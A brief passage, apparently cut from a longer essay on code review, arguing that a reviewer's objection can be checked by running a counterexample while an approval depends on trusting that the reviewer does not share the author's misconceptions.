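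Objections are easier to check than approvals. A reviewer that suspects the circle code is wrong can supply the three points above, and anyone can run the program on them and see the wrong answer without having to trust the reviewer. An approval comes with no such example, so its value depends much more on whether the reviewer shares the author's misconceptions.
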